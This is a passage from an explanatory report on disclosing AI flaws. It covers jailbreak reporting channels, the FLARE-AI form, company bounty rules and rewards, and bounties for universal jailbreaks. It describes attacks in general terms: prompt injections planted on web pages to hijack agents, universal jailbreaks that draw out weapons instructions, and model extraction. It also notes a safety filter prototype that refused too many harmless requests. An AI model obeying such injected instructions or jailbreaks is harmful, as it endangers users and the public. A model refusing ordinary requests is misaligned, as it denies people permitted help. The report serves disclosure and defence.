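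Fixing a language-model flaw is also less certain than fixing a software bug. An engineer can rewrite a faulty line of code and confirm that the old attack fails. A jailbreak rarely comes from one faulty line, so the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and a filter that catches the reported wording may miss a paraphrase. Majumdar and colleagues warn that updating a model can introduce new ways to fail, and advise organisations to verify that each fix has not caused a new problem.

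OpenAI's older bounty rules on Bugcrowd excluded model safety issues because they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. The ability to fix jailbreaks is a good reason for companies to accept reports, but blocking one class doesn't stop people from finding another.

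Ordinary software flaws can also affect many companies, as Kaminsky's discovery showed, but the vendors in that case could agree on one kind of fix and release it on the same day. Developers whose models share a jailbreak may have no code in common, so each must work out its own fix, and they will finish at different times. There may also be many such jailbreaks. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

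Flaws are also harder to report when a product is built on another company's model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may not know which model it uses, or whether the shop or the model's developer can fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling such products either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can release a safer version later, but it can't change or retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Old software also stays on unpatched computers, but the owners of those computers are usually the potential victims, so they have a reason to update. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model benefits from the flaw and will keep the old copy. A private report can still help the developer improve its next release and warn businesses that run the model, but setting a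 deadline for a fix won't get every copy repaired.

Security staff normally rate the severity of a software bug by what an attacker can do to the system, such as read or change its data, or shut it down. A jailbreak may do none of these, so its severity depends on what the model's answers let somebody do afterwards. The same jailbreak might produce an insult or instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and it takes a biologist to judge whether the instructions would work. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine, but its *Bio Bug Bounty* rewards universal jailbreaks that defeat a set of biological safety tests.

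Some failures that are minor in one conversation become serious when repeated across millions. Academics who advised on FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built alongside their survey, gave flattery and subtle misinformation as examples. The form now has separate ratings for harm to an individual and harm to society.

### The argument for ordinary disclosure rules

Some people think these differences matter less than the result. Piao and colleagues illustrate this view with a command that makes a system leak customer data. The company should fix the leak whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. On this view, existing disclosure rules cover AI flaws, and companies only need to add their AI products to the list of things people may test.

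Their survey of 264 AI companies partly supports this. Companies accepted reports of a flaw 91% of the time when their policies defined it by the security goal it violated. They always accepted flaws that let one customer reach another's data. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of the 14 cases where they mentioned it, but jailbreaks in only 3 of 11 and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in 1 of 7. The coding company Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, even though its policy never mentioned AI flaws.

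These figures cover only the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws. Some of the others may believe their existing rules are enough, and some may not have considered the issue. More than a third of the 264 had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

Piao and colleagues also compare language models to spell-checkers. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. They suggest that AI differs from earlier software in how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent. The comparison is weak for the worst jailbreaks, because a language model may supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks, while a spell-checker adds almost nothing to an abusive letter. AI companies accept some responsibility for preventing this, since they train their models to refuse such requests.

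Google has said it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense when judging whether an attacker has broken into somebody's account, but a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon is likely to harm people outside the session.

Reports of real harm also suggest that security rules leave a gap. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The 41% probably overstates their share of all AI incidents, because journalists notice offensive content more easily than a quiet theft of data, but 5% is still very low.

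*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) takes a middle position. It credits coordinated disclosure with improving software, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to have a programme for it, but argues that machine learning raises problems of its own. That seems right. A company can handle a prompt injection that steals data as an ordinary security report, though reproducing it takes some extra patience. But someone who finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons needs a reporting channel that many companies' security rules don't provide.

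### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for their 2026 FLARE-AI study. Four belong to AI companies, and two to CERT/CC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mozilla runs a bounty service called 0DIN for flaws in many companies' models, and MITRE collects attacks on AI systems in its ATLAS project.

The other four come from organisations that keep or propose records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes reports from the public and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. AIAAIC catalogues incidents and controversies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common reporting form that some governments, including the Dutch, use internally, but it has not opened the form to the public. These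 records help people notice recurring failures. They are a poor place to report an unrepaired jailbreak, because the people who run them can't fix it and publishing it would help attackers.

| System | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure | Process for sharing reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
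| Google's AI reward programme | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content report form | No | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | No | Yes | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
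| AIAAIC | No | Yes | No | 9 | 10 |
| OECD's proposed form | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. Even so, developers rarely seem to pass reports to competitors.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The two largest groups were academics, with 14 people, and AI developers, with nine. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, disclosure coordinators, bounty platforms and other bodies. The team identified five design problems from the comparison and the interviews.

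First, people can't find the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. A developer may also have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Some people give up and post their jailbreaks on social media.

The second problem is that a researcher who finds the reporting channel may still not know whether the company wants the report. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. Organisations also classify harms in incompatible ways, so their staff cannot easily use each other's records.

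The third problem is how much information the form should ask for. Reporters want a short form, while the people who check reports want details. For example, Anthropic's customers can use Claude through its website, its API, or another company's product, such as Cursor. An engineer investigating a flaw needs to know which of these the reporter used, the model's version, and the reporter's location, since local law may matter. Most forms have only a field for the model's name or a free-text box.

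Fourth, the reporting systems don't connect, so a researcher with a flaw that affects several companies has to type much the same information into several forms. No standard format lets one organisation's computers read another's reports. Coordinators want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that makes it urgent, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

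The last problem is that some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the image as proof may be committing a crime, and so may anyone who receives it. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal report and brings up directions for contacting the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the report describes a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A flaw that has not hurt anyone is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not.

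The form then shows only the questions that suit that type. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are required, and the reporter can answer "unknown" if she can't tell which system is involved. When she names a model, FLARE-AI displays the developer's relevant policies and suggests who should receive the report.

When the report is finished, she can download it and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI produces a standard file that other organisations' software can read and convert into their own format, so CERT/CC can get the details it needs without her filling in its 13 compulsory fields.

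The team tested early versions of the form by having security researchers report real flaws they had already found, then changed wording and added options where people got stuck. This is decent evidence that people can use the form. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the team leaves that question for later research. The academics the team consulted came largely from its members' own universities, so they may have been inclined to view the form favorably.

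### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI give instructions for growing a dangerous virus. To report it to all three using each company's shortest form in the study, she has to fill in 5 required fields for Anthropic, 8 or 9 for Google and 4 for OpenAI, a total of 17 or 18 across three forms.

OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules, in a copy from 2024, exclude jailbreaks and direct people to another form. If she uses OpenAI's content report form, which has 6 to 9 required fields, her total rises to between 19 and 23. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme but still encourages people to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's HackerOne form is for security vulnerabilities, and its route for weapons jailbreaks is a separate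 bounty that she can use only after being accepted. Of the four forms, only OpenAI's content form suits her report, and the company designed it mainly for ordinary users and developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons inside its product. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe how they had produced it. Google's engineers might therefore learn that one answer was bad without learning the method that could produce many more like it.

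The specialist bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic would suit the discovery better, but both require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings. Anthropic's forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another affected company, so the researcher would be wise to notify all three companies before signing either one.

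She would have found it easier to report a jailbreak that produced hacking advice. Anthropic runs an open programme for such jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. Participants don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it after agreeing a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to political pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak.

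She could use FLARE-AI to file one report, with six required fields, addressed to all three companies and CERT/CC. She would fill in 11 to 17 fewer required fields and retype less. FLARE-AI doesn't require Google to treat the jailbreak as a flaw, or any recipient to reply.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. He and Gleave suspect that companies may fail to answer such reports not only because their safety teams are small or disorganised, but also because they fear creating a record that could help somebody sue them.

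### Proposals for a shared centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) urged the AI industry to copy three practices from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes and legal protection for testers. A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates, with labels to help the recipient decide what to handle first. FLARE-AI grew out of this proposal for standard reports.

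They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive these reports and pass them on to data suppliers, developers, websites that host models, companies that build products on them, and government agencies. The public would hear about the reports after a delay, and the centre would consider requests to extend it. Majumdar and colleagues support a version in which organisations subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, could receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", while an agency could ask for everything that affects cybersecurity.

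Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse specifically for jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities, and experts would grade each jailbreak on a common scale that the major developers helped write. It would then alert all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards, the finder could publish the jailbreak, receive credit and collect a reward from a fund that the companies pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

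The common scale addresses a conflict of interest. Companies now grade jailbreaks in their own products, often by secret rules, and like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a finding that one company rates as most severe may hardly interest another. Anthropic has made a start by publishing a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

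The two authors want each company to publish a scale detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to offer an independent appeal where possible. That should work for hacking, where much of the knowledge is public. In biology, explaining exactly why one answer is more dangerous than another could teach an attacker what to ask for. A sensible compromise would be to publish the general levels and show the details only to vetted experts.

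Gleave's organisation gets work from testing models, so he has some interest in more outside testing. But the complaint about secret grading doesn't depend on trusting him, because a company that grades its own failures has an obvious reason to be lenient.

### The danger of collecting unrepaired flaws

A body that collects flaws from many companies becomes a target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues warn that their own project carries this risk, and that somebody could abuse the system for distributing reports. CERT/CC already faces the risk of theft because it holds details of unrepaired software flaws, but jailbreaks make it worse in two ways. A thief may need no technical skill to use one, since it can be text to paste into a chat window. And if companies can't fully repair some jailbreaks, the collection will hold working attacks for longer.

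FLARE-AI's designers reduce the danger by not storing reports centrally, although their plans also include a way for recipients to retrieve and export reports in bulk, which would require somebody to store them. Sending copies to many recipients also increases the chance of a leak. If 30 organisations received a report and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the repair, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26%. With three recipients it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason not to send a virus jailbreak to every database on the list. The plans would reduce this risk by giving incident databases only public information and reserving full technical details for developers.

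The jailbreak clearinghouse would carry more risk if, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it could, it hosted shared collections of jailbreaks for companies to train their filters on. The jailbreaks that help defenders would also be valuable to anyone who stole them. The clearinghouse could instead keep a short description of each jailbreak and leave the exact wording with the affected companies, but this would make it less useful for building better filters.

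Publication deadlines are also difficult to apply to dangerous jailbreaks. CERT/CC can put pressure on a slow vendor by publishing a flaw after 45 days, but no responsible body would publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons. A body like CERT/CC could instead announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak unrepaired for 45 days, without revealing how it worked. The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would allow something close to this and may be the best substitute for a publication deadline.

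Having no central body for reports is also risky, because people already post working jailbreaks online and a company can't repair a shared flaw it never hears about. There is therefore a fairly strong case for a body that passes reports to a few affected companies and then deletes the details. Keeping a permanent library of attacks is much harder to justify, at least until somebody shows that the better filters it would make possible are worth the risk of the library being stolen.

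### What operates now

A limited version of the coordination centre already exists at CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for managing software vulnerabilities. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review the reports that arrive this way. If they think it is justified, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices.

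Nobody has published figures on how many AI reports have come through this route or how many repairs followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project an early step that depends on companies choosing to take part. Mozilla's 0DIN also coordinates between reporters and affected companies, and the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles vulnerabilities more generally. No organisation has announced that it does everything the jailbreak proposal calls for, including grading on a common scale, rewards from a shared fund and repair times for each model.

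The researcher with the virus jailbreak would probably do best to send a FLARE-AI report to the three companies and CERT/CC. The report should leave out the virus instructions and offer to show the evidence privately. CERT/CC's staff know how to contact several vendors at once and hold them to a common date, but they can't make a company fix something it doesn't consider a flaw.

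## Which flaws do AI companies pay outsiders to find?

The rules of a company's disclosure programme define which reports it will treat as flaws. Piao and colleagues, whose survey of 264 AI companies supplied some of the acceptance rates above, collected these rules up to August 2025. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model developers, coding assistants and data analysis platforms. For each company they searched a database of security contact files, the main bounty platforms and the web, then checked the company's own site.

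### What 264 companies accept

The researchers found no way to report any kind of flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty program and 16% took reports without paying, while the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Some of the 96 may have a reporting channel that the researchers missed, but someone with a flaw to report would probably miss it too. Among model developers, 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

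Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The percentages in the table refer only to these companies, and each row counts only the policies that mention that type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
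| Poisoning of training data | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inference (working out private facts about training data) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Disclosure of information through unexpected behaviour | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

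The 90% for model extraction therefore represents nine of ten companies, or about 3% of the full sample. The other companies might accept a model extraction report under their general rules, but a researcher would have to submit one to find out.

Companies most readily accept reports of flaws that would harm them or their customers. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies welcome reports of model extraction because their intellectual property is at stake. They less readily accept reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations, which mostly affect other people or only the user. Companies are split almost evenly on harmful output, perhaps because the category covers both offensive answers and insecure code.

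Of the bounty programs that accepted AI flaws, 33 published their rewards. Twenty paid the same for an AI flaw as for an ordinary flaw of equal severity, nine usually paid more, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe ordinary flaws.

Piao and colleagues also sort the 264 companies into three profiles. They call 46 of the companies "proactive". Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports about AI and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, take reports about AI through a separate channel that doesn't pay.

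The 115 "silent" companies, such as Samsung and Zoom, accept reports but have not updated their rules for AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form offers categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can report such a flaw without knowing whether the company will consider it.

The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a label that makes most of them sound more hostile than they are. Only seven refuse AI reports, and the rest are the 96 with no channel at all, many of which are probably young companies that haven't got round to it. (Adding the seven to the 46 proactive companies gives 53 that mention AI in some way, slightly more than the 48 above, so the boundaries between the groups are rough.)

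### What the largest programmes pay

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and a maximum of $20,000. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

OpenAI's November 2026 increase in rewards mainly helps people who find flaws below the top level. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base award of up to $30,000, according to Pogorelec, while the base award for an exceptional flaw remains at most $100,000. The widely quoted $172,000 includes three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base award by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published total of $171,925 implies a third multiplier, of 1.15, for researchers in the top loyalty tier.

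The same bonuses explain OpenAI's example of the one-click account takeover, whose reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic. The higher figure is the $30,000 base multiplied by all three bonuses. A newcomer who wrote an excellent report about the same flaw in an older feature would get about $34,500, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing.

On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. Sridhar and Ng's estimate of how bug hunters respond to rewards implies that quadrupling them would bring only about 15% to 32% more valid reports. It comes from ordinary bounties and may not hold for such a large increase. OpenAI may care more about the quality of reports than their number, since it pays extra for a reliable demonstration that helps its engineers isolate the bug.

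In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that make an agent (a product that can take actions for its user) leak data or do something harmful. It also covers leaks of information about the model's private reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

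OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a report, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the full amount, a report must describe a severe problem that occurs consistently and recommend a way to fix or reduce it. Asking for a remedy favours problems with the product around the model. An outsider can suggest that an agent ask permission before sending an email, but she can hardly recommend how to retrain a model she can't inspect.

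OpenAI's security and safety teams review reports together and can move them between the two programmes. A prompt injection that steals data could plausibly fit either, and moving the report could change the maximum base reward from $7,500 to $30,000 or more. A researcher should therefore describe the access an attacker would gain as well as the injected text.

In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its disclosure programme for security flaws and moved all reports to a bounty on HackerOne. Under the bounty's rules, users are responsible for some risks. For example, if a user lets the coding tool Claude Code accept its own edits automatically, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic does not count the result as a vulnerability.

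Google's AI reward programme offered up to $20,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants offered up to $30,000. In 2023, Google and Microsoft were the first companies to say they wanted reports of model extraction. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey.

| Programme | Who can take part | Main flaws it covers | Highest award |
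|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | The public | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Agent hijacks, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 |
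| Google AI reward programme | The public | Some prompt attacks, model extraction | $20,000 (2025) |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | The public | Vulnerabilities in its AI assistants | $30,000 (2025) |

Researchers also want to know when they will hear back. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days but sets no deadline for a repair. In the survey, 65% of the policies that mentioned AI included some commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. These commitments ranged from a fixed number of days to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

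OpenAI asks researchers to keep a security flaw private until it has a fix, and then agrees a publication date with them. According to an older copy of its rules on Bugcrowd, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days. Microsoft also asks finders to wait for a fix, and Google has just begun publishing its highest-paid reports automatically. None of these programmes has a fixed deadline like Project Zero's, so a company that delays a fix can also delay publication.

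The public may not hear about a flaw even after a company fixes it. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products but generally reserves them for software it distributes, such as an app on the user's computer. It usually doesn't issue one for a flaw on its own servers, where ChatGPT mostly runs. Users have no fix to install, so they don't need the number to protect themselves, but researchers lose a public record of what went wrong.

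### How often must an agent hijack work?

To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, an attack that hijacks somebody's agent must succeed at least 50% of the time. The rule deals with the problem that language models can respond differently to the same input. But a researcher can run only a limited number of trials, and the success rate in those trials may differ from the long-run rate.

Suppose she plants the same harmless test instruction on a web page, sends an agent to the page 20 times from her own accounts, and sees it follow the instruction 16 times. Her observed rate is 80%. To see what long-run rates fit this result, she can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson method works reasonably well for small samples:

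(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.8, n is the 20 trials, and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.752 ± 0.168, or about 58% to 92%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so she has good evidence that the attack meets the rule. If the true rate were exactly 50%, she would see 16 or more successes only about 0.6% of the time.

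Eight successes in ten trials would also give an observed rate of 80%, but the interval would run from 49% to 94%, which narrowly includes rates below half. Twelve successes in 20 trials would be much weaker evidence of a rate above half, with an interval of 39% to 78%.

Even so, if the true rate were 58%, the bottom of the interval, an OpenAI reviewer who tried the attack ten times would have about a one in five chance of seeing fewer than five successes. The researcher should report every trial and the exact version of the product, so that the reviewer can combine both sets of results or see that the product has changed.

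The calculation also assumes that she chose the wording before she started counting. If she tried 20 different wordings that each worked half the time, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one would succeed 16 times or more. She can avoid this by using early trials to choose the best wording and then counting only new trials.

A 50% threshold saves reviewers from investigating rare failures, but it excludes some serious attacks. If 1,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works one time in ten, the attack would hijack about 100 of them, and the attacker could leave the page up for weeks. OpenAI could fairly require more trials for an attack with a low success rate, but refusing to pay for it makes sense only if the harm is also small.

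### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A company may pay several times as much for a universal jailbreak as for an agent hijack. The company writes a fixed set of forbidden questions, and participants look for one method that gets the model to answer them. Because the questions are fixed, staff have something definite to grade, unlike when a stranger sends in a screenshot of a model misbehaving.

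Anthropic announced a bounty of this kind in 2024, offering up to $15,000 for breaking safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers against written principles about what the model may discuss. Anthropic later reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break the prototype, and that none had found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version.

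Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version for a week in February 2025. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. By its own count, 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on them. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

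The public did better than the invited group in roughly the same number of hours, but the two groups faced different filters and different questions, so the results don't show that open bounties work better. The earlier filters stopped attacks partly by blocking much that wasn't an attack. For the public test, Anthropic was able to publish the number of participants and winners without publishing a jailbreak.

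In May 2025 Anthropic went back to an invitation-only bounty. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and explained that a smaller group would let staff give quick feedback. The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ended after a few days, and participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not say in its closing update how many people took part or whether anybody won a reward.

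The current programme pays more but covers less. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced released model, with the same filters customers face, and Anthropic pays more for more accurate and detailed answers. People outside the programme, such as the researcher with the virus jailbreak, can report universal jailbreaks for biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

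OpenAI has run similar private campaigns for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July 2026 the company made the GPT-5.5 campaign permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

Neither company's announcement of its permanent programme gives the number of entrants, hours worked or awards paid. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell why the rewards have risen. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because too few skilled people were applying. Similarly, a bounty that nobody has won is good evidence for the safeguards only if capable people have spent a long time trying.

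Both permanent programmes concentrate on biology, leaving less coverage of other weapons. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would have qualified for Anthropic's bounty in May 2025 but is outside the stated scope of the current one. Companies have reason to put biology first, since a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it, but the February 2025 test shows that they can write a set of chemical questions too.

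### Are the exclusions reasonable?

Few companies give the best-known argument for excluding ordinary jailbreaks, which is that a company can't fix them one at a time. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight companies said that the flaw had no demonstrable effect, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that they could not reproduce the flaw reliably, four that the risk was low, and only two that they could not fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that companies can usually fix jailbreaks therefore doesn't address most of these reasons.

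Companies can reasonably reject a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear because it has no demonstrable effect, but that is a poor reason to reject one that gives a novice useful help with a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently agree, since they pay tens of thousands of dollars for some jailbreaks of that kind. Their bounties also weaken the argument that jailbreaks can't fit into a reward programme, at least where a company can write a fixed test.

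Cost is a better argument for excluding ordinary jailbreaks from bounty programs. Anyone can produce hundreds of slightly different prompts that get a mildly forbidden answer, and a company that paid for each would soon be paying for rewordings of the same prompt. Staff would also have to read them all, and bounty programs already receive too many machine-written reports. So it's reasonable not to pay for minor jailbreaks, provided the company still reads a sample of them to see which safeguards are failing.

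Some dangerous jailbreaks are neither minor nor universal. One might reliably produce help with a single chemical weapon, for example, but fail on everything else. OpenAI might consider such a jailbreak case by case or pay for a partial success in biology, but a researcher can't plan weeks of work around a payment the company may decide not to make. Separate sets of test questions for chemistry and other fields, with fixed rewards for partial success, would solve much of this problem.

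### Secrecy agreements and severity

Researchers objected to secrecy well before the jailbreak bounties. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, TechTarget noted that the rules forbade participants from publishing what they found, and that such agreements had long frustrated researchers. These agreements let a company fix a flaw without telling anyone it existed. They also deny the finder public credit, which matters to people who hope a good discovery will help them get a job.

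The terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty require several kinds of secrecy, some easier to defend than others. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Keeping the questions secret is clearly sensible, because publishing them would spoil the test and might show an attacker what to ask. Other participants may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

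A permanent ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify. A fixed jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model, which is a reason to delay publication but a better reason to let the finder warn the competitor privately. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security flaws, encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations. The company's open programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking also lets researchers report their findings elsewhere. The biology bounty could adopt that rule and still keep the dangerous details from the public.

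The terms are also one-sided. Anthropic may keep, share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation, but participants need its consent to discuss their own work. A company that pays for research can expect to use it, but it could also agree to credit the finder and allow a short public description once the flaw is fixed.

OpenAI and Anthropic also grade the findings they pay for, and each saves money by grading low. OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd start with the platform's standard severity ratings but let OpenAI change them at its sole discretion, with a detailed explanation if it lowers one. Anthropic grades jailbreaks against an internal rubric and decides for itself whether the information is harmful enough to earn a reward.

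One payment shows why researchers may distrust how OpenAI grades flaws. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI paid a group called Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let the group read private chats. The same article gives access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, which could earn up to $100,000. The lower payment may have been fair, since the flaw may have been hard to exploit or affected few people, but an outsider can't judge that without seeing how OpenAI graded it.

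Piao and colleagues report that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, and that Google explains how it assesses a flaw's likely impact and the probability of an attack. A biology bounty could also explain more of its grading in advance, at least by publishing what it pays for each level of severity.

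## Can outside testers be protected from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans?

Outside testers need access to a product, and the company that runs it can ban their accounts. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen was testing whether Midjourney, an image generator, would reproduce scenes from well-known films. After he reported his first results, Midjourney banned him and changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against anyone who used the service to try to violate copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), he opened two more accounts, lost those too and got no refund, but finished the project.

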